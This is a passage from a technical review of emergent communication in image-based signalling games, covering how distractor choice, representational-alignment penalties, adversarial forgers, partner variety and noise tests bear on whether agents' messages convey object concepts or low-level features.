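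The study of frozen networks offers a clearer example of such a mixture. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a message into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature picked out black dogs of various breeds on white backgrounds, including a drawing, and seemed to represent a fairly abstract concept. Among photographs of places, the same feature picked out killer whales and people in black clothes, mostly against white backgrounds, and no dogs.

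Label-based scores can't show how much of a code is about objects, because a consistent meaning that matches no label scores low. *EmCom-Diffusion* (Omoto and Taniguchi, 2026) avoids labels by training an image generator to redraw each photograph from the agents' message alone. The agents' messages scored 0.25 on a similarity scale, compared with 0.02 for random messages and 0.44 for human captions. The messages therefore contained a good deal of information about how the photographs looked, but the method couldn't determine whether it was about the objects' identity, layout or texture.

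## Choosing targets and distractors that reward concepts

Altering each agent's copy of a picture makes some low-level features unreliable. Designers can also change what a message needs to convey by choosing which pictures appear in a round. If the target is a giraffe and the distractors are a fire hydrant and a surfer, a message meaning "giraffe" identifies the target, but so does one meaning "mostly yellow". If every distractor is also a giraffe, "giraffe" is useless, and the agents need to communicate something like the angle of the neck or the colour of the sky.

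Denamganaï states that coarse messages are enough when distractors are drawn evenly from the whole collection, but that the sender must encode a detail when the distractors differ from the target only in that detail. Omoto and Taniguchi kept the receiver and the messages fixed and changed only the distractors. With 32 candidates, the receiver found the target 98.8% of the time among random distractors, but only 71.4% of the time among the pictures most similar to it.

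Realistic distractors can also give agents a new shortcut. In 2018, Lazaridou and colleagues tried distractors that tend to occur alongside the target in the real world. The agents soon reached up to 40% success, probably by guessing among the candidates that matched the target's general topic, but then took longer to learn a full code.

### Direct, indirect and no signal about categories

Bernard, Mickus and Takamura (2024), in *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game*, asked how much help agents need from the choice of pictures before they communicate about categories. They used computer-generated pictures of a single object on a grey background. The object is a cube or a sphere, large or small, red or blue, at the top or bottom, and on the left or right. Each of the 32 combinations is a category. Pictures from the same category can differ in the background's shade of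 grey, the lighting, and the object's exact colour, position and rotation.

The sender sees one picture, without the distractor, and sends a sequence of symbols from a vocabulary of 16. The receiver then chooses between a target and one distractor. Both agents have convolutional networks that first learned to reproduce pictures, without labels, and that go on learning during the game. The researchers trained on 22 categories, in three environments:

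| Signal about categories | Receiver's target | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Another picture from the sender's category | From a different category |
| Indirect | The sender's own picture | From a different category |
| None | The sender's own picture | Any picture |

By this classification, the original different-image game gives a direct signal, and the same-image game gives an indirect one because its two pictures always showed different concepts.

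Bernard and colleagues expected agents to describe image-specific details, such as the background, whenever these were enough to win. That is the case in the last two environments.

### Abstractness and category communication efficiency

To test this, they needed to know whether messages conveyed the category, details of the particular picture, or both. Let *A* be the picture the sender saw, *m* its message, *B* another picture from the same category and *D* a picture from a different one. As before, *R* is the probability that the receiver gives to a candidate. The two scores are

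abstractness = 2 × *R*(*B* | *m*, *A*, *B*)

category communication efficiency = *R*(*B* | *m*, *B*, *D*)

Abstractness tests whether the receiver can tell the sender's picture from another of the same category. If the message doesn't distinguish them, the receiver gives each a probability of 0.5 and abstractness is 1. If the receiver confidently picks *A*, abstractness is close to 0. Efficiency tests whether a message about one picture leads the receiver to another picture of the same category.

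Suppose the sender sees a small red cube on dark grey. If the receiver must choose between that picture and one of a small red cube on light grey in the same corner, it gives the light-grey picture a probability of 0.45, so abstractness is 0.90. If it must choose between the light-grey picture and a large blue sphere, it gives the cube 0.98, which is the efficiency. Both scores are high, so these agents have mostly conveyed the category.

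Neither score is enough alone, as four idealised kinds of message show:

| What the message conveys | Abstractness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| The exact shade of the background | Near 0 | About 0.5 |
| The category and the exact shade | Near 0 | Up to 1 |
| The category only | 1 | 1 |

An empty message gets the highest possible abstractness score. A message can score high on efficiency by describing image-specific details, because pictures from the same category tend to look more alike than pictures from different categories. When both scores are high, the message leaves out the details that distinguish *A* from *B* but still leads the receiver to the right category.

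### Agents that moved to categories unprompted

Bernard and colleagues trained 40 pairs of agents in each environment. Training lasted 1,000 epochs of 128,000 rounds each, except in the environment without a signal, where they stopped after 200 epochs because further training made little difference. They also trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, to predict each feature of the object from how often each symbol occurred in the message. Random guessing would be right half the time.

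The table gives medians, taken at the point where each pair's efficiency was highest.

| Signal | Abstractness | Efficiency | Shape | Size | Colour | Left or right | Top or bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.99 | 0.99 | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Indirect | 0.85 | 0.99 | 82% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| None | 0.51 | 0.77 | 62% | 87% | 68% | 81% | 75% |

The direct signal worked as expected, but the result for the indirect signal went against the researchers' hypothesis. An abstractness of 0.85 means the receiver gave the sender's own picture a probability of 57% and the other picture 43%, even though the two could have very different backgrounds. The messages mainly described the category, with a little image-specific detail.

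The agents quickly learned to communicate about particular pictures, and abstractness was low at first. It then rose gradually over hundreds of epochs, even though the agents could already win by using image-specific details and the reward didn't penalise this.

Bernard and colleagues suggest that a receiver that only compares pictures from different categories may learn to separate them by category, which gives the sender a weak incentive to do the same. The structure of the networks may also have helped. Another possible reason is that a category code never produces a tie here, since the distractor always differs from the target in at least one of the five features. A code for the background fails whenever the two backgrounds are nearly the same shade. Both strategies win most rounds, but only the category code removes the last few errors, and this small advantage might take a long time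 to have an effect.

A small change in how distractors are chosen can make messages much less abstract. In the environment without a signal, which has 22 equally common categories, a random distractor comes from the target's category in only about one round in 22. The other rounds are identical to those in the game with an indirect signal. Yet abstractness was 0.51 instead of 0.85, and efficiency fell to 0.77. A perfect category code would still have won almost 98% of rounds, so the agents missed a good solution that the reward barely discouraged.

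"Category" also has a narrow meaning in this study. A program could find the colour, size and position of a lone object by counting and locating red or blue pixels, without recognising a cube or a sphere. Of the five features, shape is the closest to an object concept, but the messages conveyed it worst in every environment. The agents moved from accidental details to stable ones, which isn't quite the same as moving from low-level features to object concepts.

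### What this changes about the 2018 result

The agents with an indirect signal saw identical pictures, yet their messages became more abstract. The 2018 experiment therefore doesn't show that agents that see identical pictures will always settle on low-level details, even if such details are enough to win.

The two set-ups differ in several ways that could explain the contrast:

| | 2018 same-image game | 2024 indirect signal |
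|---|---|---|
| Sender sees | Target and distractor | Target only |
| Message | One symbol | A sequence of symbols |
| Visual network | Fixed VGG | Learns during the game |
| Pictures | Photographs of 463 concepts | Rendered objects in 32 categories |
| Training rounds | 1.6 million | 128 million |

Whether the sender sees the distractor may matter most. The sender in Bouchacourt and Baroni's experiment saw both pictures and could simply compare them, whereas a sender that sees only the target has to describe it.

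Training time may matter too. The 2018 agents played only as many rounds as Bernard and colleagues' agents did in 12.5 epochs, and most of the rise in the latter's abstractness came long after that. But in the 2018 run that Bouchacourt and Baroni tracked, the similarity scores settled early and showed no sign of shifting later. Nobody has shown that 80 times as much training would have changed the 2018 agents.

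The direct signal doesn't guarantee that agents will communicate about concepts either. The 2018 agents that trained on different images had that signal, and they still communicated well about noise. When the two agents see different pictures of the same concept, a randomly varying background becomes useless, but they can still use the colours and textures that the pictures share.

### A third network that forges pictures

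Both the direct and the indirect signal require category labels, if only to choose the distractors. Bernard and colleagues also looked for a method that would work without labels. They first added random noise to the pictures so that the agents couldn't rely on the exact brightness of a pixel. This made training less reliable and had no visible benefit. Noise had also had little effect in Mihai and Hare's game.

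They then added an *adversary*, a third network that reads the sender's message and paints a picture from it. The receiver has to learn to pick the target out of three candidates: the target, the distractor and the forgery. Its loss is

−ln *R*(target | *m*, target, distractor, forgery)

while the adversary learns to make the receiver choose the forgery. If the message conveys only a shade of grey, the adversary can paint that shade, and the receiver can't use the message to reject the result. The receiver should therefore come to rely on information that is harder to forge. The sender's reward still depends only on whether the receiver can tell the target from the distractor, so the pressure reaches the sender through the receiver's habits.

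Networks that generate pictures leave visible flaws, which would have revealed the forgeries to the receiver. The researchers therefore passed the real pictures through a similar network first, so that the real ones had flaws too.

In the environment without a signal, the adversary raised abstractness from 0.51 to 0.59. In a permutation test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 2%. The increase corresponds to a rise from 26% to 30% in the probability that the receiver chose the other picture from the same category. Efficiency stayed at 0.77, so the messages contained less image-specific detail but were no better at conveying the category. The decision trees predicted size and position more accurately and colour less accurately, while their accuracy for shape stayed near 61%.

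Many of the forgeries had serious defects, but they often reproduced the background correctly. This fits the idea that the agents had been using the background and that the adversary made it less useful. The gain was small compared with the 0.85 that agents reached when distractors never came from the target's category. When agents had that indirect signal, the adversary made messages more abstract early in training but not by the end.

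### Agents that can afford to ignore a feature

Agents can score high on both abstractness and efficiency and still ignore a feature of the objects. Bernard and Mickus (2023), in *So many design choices*, had used the same kind of rendered objects, always with a direct signal, to train 1,120 pairs of agents with different combinations of design choices. Training used 16 of the 32 categories, selected so that any two differed in at least two features. The agents could therefore ignore any one feature without ever losing a training round because of it.

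Abstractness averaged 0.99 over the successful runs, so the messages left out almost all image-specific detail. In the best-performing group of designs, decision trees could recover colour, size and position from the messages with 96% to 100% accuracy, but shape with only 53% to 66%. The agents could omit one feature, and they consistently omitted shape, which seems to be the hardest to see.

Efficiency hardly registers this. If agents ignore shape completely, they have to guess only when the distractor differs from the target in shape and nothing else, which is true of one of the 31 other categories. Their best possible score is

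(30 + 0.5)/31 = 98.4%

The best design scored 98.5%. The later agents with a direct signal scored 98.6%, and their messages conveyed shape with only 64% accuracy.

The choice of distractors helped here too. Bernard and Mickus recorded which pairs of categories the agents confused and used those pairs more often in training. For agents with pretrained visual networks, this raised efficiency from 95.9% to 98.3%. The method couldn't help much with shape, because no training pair differed in shape alone. A training term that encouraged agents to vary their choices helped more, raising accuracy for shape by about six to ten percentage points.

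### Communicating about sets of pictures

If the target is a single picture of a blue circle, it's hard to tell whether the message means "blue" or "blue circle", since both fit. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (Mu and Goodman, 2021) replaces the single target with a set. The sender sees several targets that belong to one concept and several distractors that don't, with the targets marked. The receiver reads the message and decides separately for each picture whether it is a target, so chance accuracy is 50%.

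Showing agents sets of targets and distractors, instead of one of each, makes accidental details much less useful. Suppose half of all pictures have a dark background, whatever they show. Background darkness would separate one target from one distractor half the time, but ten targets from ten distractors only about once in 500,000 rounds.

Mu and Goodman compared three games. In the reference game, all the targets are copies of one picture. In the set-reference game, the targets are different pictures and both agents see the same ones. In the concept game, each agent sees its own pictures of the concept, so the receiver has to recognise examples the sender never saw.

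The researchers used two image collections, ShapeWorld and Birds. ShapeWorld contains simple coloured shapes, and each round uses ten targets and ten distractors. Its 312 concepts for the set games include "red and triangle" and "blue or not circle". The researchers chose many distractors to be near misses, such as red squares and blue triangles for "red and triangle". Birds contains photographs of bird species, and each round uses five targets and five distractors.

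*Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) measured how well messages matched concepts. It resembles nMI but subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so random messages score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

| Pictures | Game | Success, familiar concepts | Success, new concepts | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeWorld | Reference | 97% | 98% | 0.04 |
| ShapeWorld | Set-reference | 92% | 87% | 0.59 |
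| ShapeWorld | Concept | 88% | 75% | 0.66 |
| Birds | Reference | 93% | 89% | 0.05 |
| Birds | Set-reference | 89% | 78% | 0.17 |
| Birds | Concept | 88% | 73% | 0.26 |

The most successful agents again had the least conceptual messages. The sender used a wide variety of messages for different red triangles in the reference game, but usually sent the same five symbols for all of them in the concept game.

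The agents' scores on games they hadn't trained for support this. With ShapeWorld, agents trained on the reference game scored 56% on the set-reference game and 50% on the concept game, which is chance. Agents trained on the set-reference game scored 90% on the concept game, even though both agents had always seen the same pictures in training. With Birds, the corresponding scores were 64%, 56% and 75%. Training on sets can therefore push agents towards general features even when both agents see the same pictures, though less reliably with photographs.

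Increasing the number of targets also helped, making messages for similar concepts more similar in both set games and with both collections. With only one target, giving each agent its own picture helped with Birds but not with ShapeWorld.

The method needs labels to assemble the sets, and an AMI of 0.26 for Birds shows that the agents were far from using one message per species. Agents can also communicate only part of a concept. In the ShapeWorld set games, they tended to get stuck at about 83% success because they used colour and ignored shape, much like Bernard and Mickus's agents. Mu and Goodman got past this by making the sender pick some of its symbols at random during training, so that it explored other codes.

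Larger sets also can't rule out low-level features that every member of a concept shares, so the agents may have separated bird species by plumage colour.

### Distractors of graded similarity

Harder distractors don't necessarily produce more conceptual messages. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained agents on COCO photographs with four levels of distractor difficulty. For a giraffe, the distractors could be random pictures, pictures from nine other categories, pictures from the same broad group (such as a cow) or pictures that also contained a giraffe.

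The sender saw only the target and sent six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The receiver chose among ten candidates. Both agents used the same visual network, pretrained on ImageNet. Levy and colleagues then trained a system to translate the messages into English, giving it messages and human captions without telling it which belonged together. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with human captions of the same picture.

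| Distractors | Success | Vocabulary used | Message entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 68% | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Other categories | 78% | 66% | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Same broad group | 77% | 73% | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| Same category | 71% | 56% | 6.8 | 7.4 |

Each success rate comes from a test with the same kind of distractors as in training, so the lower figures partly reflect harder tests. Entropy measures how varied the messages were.

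Distractors from the same broad group led to the most varied messages. Agents in the hardest game, with distractors from the same category, used the fewest symbols and the least varied messages, although Levy and colleagues had expected this game to produce the most detailed communication. The researchers hypothesize that these agents relied on low-level features such as camera angle, background and object size, which take few symbols to describe.

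The reward does give the agents a reason to use low-level features, because a message that meant only "giraffe" would leave all ten candidates tied and win 10% of the time. The agents must have used something else, but Levy and colleagues didn't identify what. COCO photographs often show several kinds of object, so the agents could also have told two giraffe pictures apart by the zebra in one of them.

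Messages from the game with distractors from other categories were the easiest to translate. That game used the same arrangement as Bernard and colleagues' indirect signal, and the result agrees with the MNIST experiment in which Ben Zion and colleagues excluded distractors showing the target's digit. Levy and colleagues also ran a separate check on photographs with a single kind of object. For 67% of the messages, more than half of the pictures the message was used for belonged to one broad group, and for 23% of the messages, more than 90% did.

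The translations are limited evidence that the messages convey concepts. The BLEU score of 9.2 is low, though well above the 0.07 for messages from untrained agents. The translation system also sometimes added objects that weren't in the picture. Messages from the same-category game translated better than those from the random and broad-group games, but Levy and colleagues attribute this to the same-category agents using a simple, predictable code. A message can therefore be fairly easy to translate without being especially conceptual.

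## Penalising drift from the input and training with varied partners

Even with carefully chosen pictures, the agents can still represent them in any way that wins the game. Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) tried to control the representations directly in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*. They thought researchers had adopted the noise test from the 2018 experiment but neglected its main result, that the agents' representations drifted away from the input as they became more similar to each other.

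### The same drift with newer visual networks

Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the standard game from the EGG toolkit. The sender sees only the target and sends up to two symbols from a vocabulary of 40, and the receiver chooses between two photographs. Both agents receive vectors from DINOv2, a frozen visual network trained on unlabelled images. Each agent has a trainable layer that converts these vectors into its own representations. The researchers took 1,200 photographs from COCO, trained the agents on 80% of them, and repeated the experiment with 15 random seeds.

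As in the 2018 results, the RSA score between the two agents rose during training, while each agent's score with the input fell. This happened with all 42 tested combinations of vocabulary size and message length. It also happened with a pretrained ResNet or CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, in place of DINOv2. The drift was greatest with CLIP. Larger vocabularies reduced it but longer messages didn't, perhaps because agents with few symbols have to compress the vectors more.

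In the 2018 work, the sender saw both pictures, so the drift might have been a side effect of comparing them. The new result makes that explanation less likely, because this sender never saw the distractor.

The trained agents also beat chance on pairs of noise images. This is less surprising because the distractors always came from the target's category, as in Levy and colleagues' hardest game, so naming only the category could not distinguish the target from them.

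### A penalty with three terms

To stop the drift, Kouwenhoven and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (1 − RSA between the agents) + (1 − RSA of the sender with the input) + (1 − RSA of the receiver with the input)

RSA depends on ranks, which change in jumps and so block backpropagation much as discrete symbols do. The researchers therefore used a smooth approximation to ranking.

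The first term alone wouldn't be enough, because two agents can agree perfectly with each other after both have drifted from the input. The successful same-image agents of 2018 had average scores of 0.98 with each other and 0.33 with the input. Their first term would have been 0.02, so training would have had almost nothing to correct. The other two terms would have added 0.67 each, for a total of 1.36.

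The last two terms, however, could work without the first, because if both agents' rankings of image pairs exactly match the input's, they also match each other. An agent could compute its own term without its partner's representations, whereas the first term requires the agents to share them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that people don't communicate this way and describe the penalty as a step that needs refining.

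### Less drift, but the same behaviour

With the penalty, all three RSA scores rose during training and stayed high afterwards. The agents were just as successful on COCO photographs as they were without it. This is evidence against Bouchacourt and Baroni's suggestion that agents seem to have to drift to communicate, at least in this version of the game.

But the agents still beat chance on noise. One likely reason is that the penalty controls how the representations are arranged and doesn't directly affect what the messages convey. An agent that left DINOv2's vectors unchanged would have a perfect RSA score with the input but could still base its messages on an arbitrary weighted sum of their entries.

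The penalty may even make noise easier to communicate about. The agents' RSA score with each other on noise was 0.54 with the penalty and 0.43 without it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tentatively suggest that this explains the agents' continued success. Keeping both agents close to the same visual network may help them, as sharing one helped the agents without augmentation in Dessì and colleagues' study.

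The researchers also tested the agents on Winoground, a collection of 400 pairs of images whose captions use the same words in a different order. One pair shows a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. The agents saw only the pictures. They scored above chance but well below their COCO results, and the penalty didn't help.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues read this as a sign that the agents hadn't developed structured messages about concepts. But Winoground provides little evidence about whether the agents had names for objects. A sender that named objects perfectly would produce "tree" and "car" for both pictures, so it would fail unless it could also describe how the objects were related. Success would be ambiguous too, because the two photographs usually differ in colour and layout.

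### What topographic similarity measures

The same experiments raised a problem for *topographic similarity*, a common score for how structured a protocol is. It is the Spearman correlation between input distances and message distances over all pairs of inputs. Message distance can be the number of symbols that differ and, for objects with listed attributes, input distance can be the share of attributes that differ.

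Here are two codes for four objects:

| Object | Structured code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | bb |
| Blue circle | ba | ab |
| Blue square | bb | ba |

In the structured code, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Objects that differ in one attribute have messages that differ in one symbol, so topographic similarity is 1. In the scrambled code, the messages for the red circle and the red square share no symbols, and the score is −0.5. Both codes identify every object, so agents could win every round with either.

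Researchers often treat a high score as evidence of a meaningful protocol. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), which studies agents that forage together, describes high scores as reflecting "a structured and grounded communication protocol". *From Signals to Structure* (2026) uses topographic similarity as its main indicator of compositional structure, in which the parts of a message have meanings that combine.

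In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' experiments without the penalty, topographic similarity correlated with the RSA score between the two agents (0.84). They suggest that the receiver has to match its representations to the sender's using only the messages, which is easier when the messages are consistent and structured. On this view, topographic similarity indirectly measures how closely the agents agree.

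A correlation can't establish this explanation. Topographic similarity also had a correlation of 0.86 with success on new photographs, so some runs may have gone better in every respect. Still, the result means researchers can't attribute a higher topographic similarity to better messages without checking whether the agents' representations have also moved closer together. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting RSA scores.

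When the inputs are photographs, topographic similarity also shares a weakness of the reconstruction objective, because it is only as meaningful as the distances between them. The penalty raised topographic similarity without improving the Winoground results, so agents can score higher without gaining any new ability.

### Why different partners make a private code harder to keep

Kouwenhoven and colleagues studied only two agents and noted that the drift might depend on that number. An agent with a single partner can rely on any feature that the partner also computes. If both use the same visual network, these features include every entry of the input vector and every weighted sum of entries.

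If the agents have different visual networks, the seventh entry in the sender's vector may have no counterpart in the receiver's. The sender can still base its message on that entry, but the receiver has to estimate it from its own vector. Suppose both agents see the same two pictures and the sender signals which has the larger value for that entry. By the formula for the different-image game, the receiver picks the right picture 60% of the time if its estimated differences correlate with the sender's at 0.3, and 90% of the time if they correlate at 0.95. Training therefore favours features that both networks capture well. A sender with several different receivers needs features that all of them capture.

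Object categories are good candidates, but so is brightness. Variety works against features that are peculiar to one network, and many low-level features aren't.

A much simpler experiment shows how a pair can coordinate without a common understanding. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had agents play a signalling game in which they shared only the signal and the reward, so the sender couldn't see what the receiver did. All the groups learned to coordinate perfectly, but in some pairs the sender would have responded to its own signal with a different action from the receiver's. Those agents couldn't coordinate with new partners. The mismatch didn't arise in groups of at least three agents that all interacted with one another. Such groups agree on what a signal means, but they could still agree on a low-level meaning.

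### A community of seven visual networks

Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues tested varied partners on photographs in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023, later revised). They used seven pretrained networks with different designs. Five were trained on ImageNet with labels, one on COCO, and one on ImageNet without labels. The researchers froze these networks and trained only small layers for sending and receiving messages. Each message was a vector of 16 or 64 numbers, and the receiver chose among 64 candidates, so chance accuracy was 1.6%.

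The experiments compared pairs in which the sender and receiver used the same network, pairs in which they used different networks, and a population of seven senders and seven receivers that played in random pairings. The table shows average success with 64-number messages. In the single-category test, the receiver chose among 32 candidates, all from the target's category, so chance was 3.1%.

| Test pictures | Same network | Different networks | Population |
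|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Single category | 47.4% | 48.6% | 36.5% |
| New categories | 94.8% | 82.2% | 72.2% |
| Scenes | 100% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| Celebrity faces | 98.1% | 48.1% | 38.3% |

Agents with different networks could communicate about familiar categories as well as agents with identical ones. On faces, however, success fell by half. Telling faces apart depends on fine details, and Mahaut and colleagues conjecture that agents with different networks are less likely to settle on the low-level features that would help. This would be expected if variety makes private codes harder to maintain. The single-category test also depends on fine details, but using different networks did not affect success there when messages had 64 numbers. When messages had 16 numbers, it lowered success from 47% to 31%.

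The population and all the pairs scored at chance on noise. That includes the pairs with identical networks, so the variety of partners can't explain the result. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' agents also shared a frozen pretrained network but scored above chance. Unlike that study, Mahaut and colleagues used random distractors from any category, about 45,000 training photographs instead of 960, and vectors instead of symbols. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

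### Evidence for high-level content

Mahaut and colleagues also looked for signs that the messages conveyed what the pictures showed. Besides the feature for black dogs on white backgrounds, their sparse autoencoder found features for aeroplanes, for cups and other food containers, and for vehicles together with large animals. To guard against seeing patterns that weren't there, one researcher sorted 30 sets of pictures without knowing which features they came from. The researcher recognised the sets associated with faces and with places far more often than expected by chance.

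They then altered the pictures that both agents saw. Blurring lowered success much more than removing colour, changing colours or resizing. People also find it harder to recognise objects in blurred pictures than in grey ones, so the agents seem to depend on some of the same information as people. The results suggest that the messages are not based on overall colour, but they may be based on texture, because blurring destroys fine texture as well as object detail.

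The receiver's mistakes are perhaps better evidence. In the errors the researchers examined for one pair, the receiver usually chose a picture from the target's category. In one case it chose a photograph of a rocket when the target was a drawing of one, though the two had little colour or texture in common. Other errors involved similar shapes and textures, and some had no obvious explanation.

Much of this content could have come from pretraining, since most of the networks had already learned to classify the same kinds of picture. To check this, Mahaut and colleagues had agents with identical networks play without communication training. They used k-means to cluster the network's output vectors, and each message was the number of the picture's cluster. These agents succeeded 50% of the time on familiar categories and 21% on new ones, well below the trained agents. Training had made the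 messages better at distinguishing pictures, but this comparison can't show whether it had made them more conceptual.

### Where populations did not help

The senders in the population converged on a shared code. They produced similar messages for the same picture, and a classifier trained on one sender's messages worked about as well on another's. When the researchers froze this code, a new agent learned it quickly, but new agents learned the codes of single pairs about as easily.

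The population did worse than separately trained pairs on every row of the table, with the largest gaps on unfamiliar pictures and in the single-category test. The only exception among these tests of generalisation was with 16-number messages, where the population did better than pairs with different networks on new categories (72% to 63%) and in the single-category test (35% to 31%).

The population had more difficulty with discrete symbols. With 256 symbols, success on familiar categories was 78% for pairs with the same network, 71% for pairs with different networks and 62% for the population. The researchers also noticed, but did not formally test, that the senders sometimes kept separate codes and the receivers learned all of them. Training with varied partners doesn't force agents to share a code if the receivers can learn several.

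Other studies have found that adding agents alone is not enough. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022), the receiver had to name all four attributes of artificial objects. When all the agents learned at the same speed, larger populations didn't develop more structured messages and were slightly less successful on new objects.

When the agents learned at different speeds, increasing the population from 2 senders and 2 receivers to 20 of each raised topographic similarity by 22% on average. This may be because slow receivers force senders to use codes that are easy to learn. But the best small group, with fast senders and slow receivers, did better than the large populations. These agents received lists of attributes, so the experiment can't show whether varied partners discourage agents from communicating about low-level features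 in photographs. It also relies on topographic similarity, which Kouwenhoven and colleagues later questioned as a measure.

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports that populations of ten agents succeeded at the game whether or not training encouraged them to imitate one another. Without imitation, they had the highest success on three of four datasets but significantly weaker conventions, so high success again didn't mean a strongly shared code. Verma's finding that populations could push agents towards high-level features is therefore encouraging but not a general rule.

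### How different the partners can be

If partners have very different visual networks, they may share too little to form detailed concepts. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, varied this difference in a game without a reward for picking a target. Two agents see separately cropped and flipped versions of a COCO photograph. One proposes a caption of five arbitrary symbols, and the other compares it with a caption of its own. It accepts the proposal with probability

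min(1, *p*(*h* | proposal)/*p*(*h* | own caption))

where *h* is the listener's representation of the picture and *p* is how well a caption predicts it, according to the listener. The listener then trains on whichever caption it kept, and the agents swap roles.

The researchers tested three pairs of frozen visual networks. MAE is a network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. Matching success is how often an agent picked its partner's caption for a picture out of ten, where chance is 10%. A shared caption is one that both agents gave to the same ten or more test pictures.

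| Visual networks | RSA between networks | Matching success | Shared captions | Object categories per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical DINOv2 | 1.00 | 92% | 78 | 9.5 |
| Large and small DINOv2 | 0.42 | 88% | 47 | 8.7 |
| DINOv2 and MAE | 0.07 | 59% | 11 | 20.7 |

The last column gives the effective number of object categories, which depends on how evenly they occur. It is high partly because COCO photographs often show several objects. With moderately different networks, the agents shared fewer captions, but each was about as specific as before. With very different networks, the few remaining captions covered a much wider range of objects and reflected the DINOv2 agent's view of the pictures more than the MAE agent's. Each condition had only three runs, so the small difference in object categories between the first two rows may be due to chance.

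In Mahaut and colleagues' community, by contrast, the similarity between two visual networks didn't predict how well the agents communicated. Most of those networks had learned from the same labels, and the agents' messages could carry much more information than five symbols can.

Ochiai and colleagues also tried making the listener accept every proposal. For the moderately different networks, the two agents' captions still had an RSA score of 0.77 with each other, but the agents used an average of only 3.5 distinct captions instead of 91. As with the first term of the RSA penalty, the agents can easily agree with each other if nothing ties their agreement to the pictures. This study had no noise test, so it can't show whether the more successful agents would have avoided low-level features.

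Messages can carry traces of a low-level feature even when the receiver has no way to perceive it. Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, trained a sender that heard sounds with a receiver that saw pictures, and compared them with a pair in which both agents heard sounds. With messages of ten binary digits, the two pairs were about equally successful, at 81% and 82%. When artificial sounds differed only in frequency, messages for low frequencies tended to cluster. The clusters were clearest when both agents could hear, but still visible when the receiver could only see. This can happen because a sender tends to give similar messages to similar inputs.

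## What the noise test and other diagnostics can establish

Success on noise doesn't prove that agents have a low-level protocol, because agents that use object concepts on photographs can also succeed on noise. Chance performance doesn't prove that they have a better protocol either, since agents can rely entirely on low-level features and still fail. Researchers often make both inferences when they treat the noise test as pass or fail.

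### Success on noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents scored 95% and 87% on noise, which proves that their protocols can work without objects. The agents may still have responded to the objects in photographs, because agents that do so might also succeed on noise.

Suppose two agents name objects. Each agent finds the class that VGG scores highest, and the symbol stands for that class. VGG calculates its class scores as weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers in the layer before, plus a constant, so the agents can calculate them for any list of 4,096 numbers. They have no symbol for "none of these", so even a noise vector gets a class, perhaps "teapot". The receiver computes the same class for the same vector, so it has to guess only when both candidates are in that class. If noise vectors fell evenly into 1,000 classes, these agents would win 99.95% of rounds. With 20 equally common classes,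 they would win 97.5%.

Agents that name objects would have to guess when shown noise only if something stopped them from naming the noise. The 2018 agents probably weren't naming objects, but the noise test is weaker evidence of this than the same-image agents' drop to 72% when the sender and receiver saw different photographs.

A protocol can also carry information about both low-level features and object categories. The agents that Dessì and colleagues trained without augmentation and with separate visual networks did far better than chance on noise, but their symbols also matched ImageNet's categories weakly, at a rate better than chance. Success on noise therefore doesn't show that the symbols are unrelated to objects.

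### Vectors or pixels

Later studies often link the 2018 result to pixels. Kouwenhoven and colleagues write that the agents most likely focused on spurious features, such as pixel intensities. Mahaut and colleagues describe success on noise as a sign of "pixel-level image features". Facebook's summary mentions "patterns of visual noise".

Bouchacourt and Baroni note that the variance of the noise has no effect once each vector is divided by its length, which makes sense only if the noise replaced VGG's output. If they had passed noise images through VGG, dividing the output by its length wouldn't in general have cancelled out the variance of the pixels. Their wording makes it easy to think they did, because the introduction refers to "pseudo-images" and the paper prints a pair of them as pictures, although the caption calls them noise vectors. A list of 4,096 numbers fits exactly into a 64-by-64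 square, which may be how the vectors came to look like images.

The 2018 agents therefore received no pixels. Each number in their input depended on the whole photograph, after many layers of processing by a network trained to recognise objects, so they couldn't have read off the brightness of a single pixel. "Low-level" is a better description of how they seem to have compared the vectors than of what the vectors contained.

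The agents in the 2021 study learned from pixels, so they could have used pixel intensities. Dessì and colleagues suggested this in brackets, with a question mark, but didn't test it.

### Failure on noise

Noise images, unlike noise vectors, have to pass through the visual network first, so agents can fail in new ways. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often converge on a constant, which is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing any input. A sender that behaved like this would emit the same symbol for every noise image, and the receiver would have to guess, whatever the symbols meant for photographs.

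Noise images are also nearly identical in many low-level respects, such as their average pixel value. Each of the 2021 noise images was 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 random numbers. The average of that many standard normal values has a standard deviation of about 0.003. With pixel values scaled in the usual way for visual networks, the averages of a snow scene and a dark garage differ by hundreds of times that amount.

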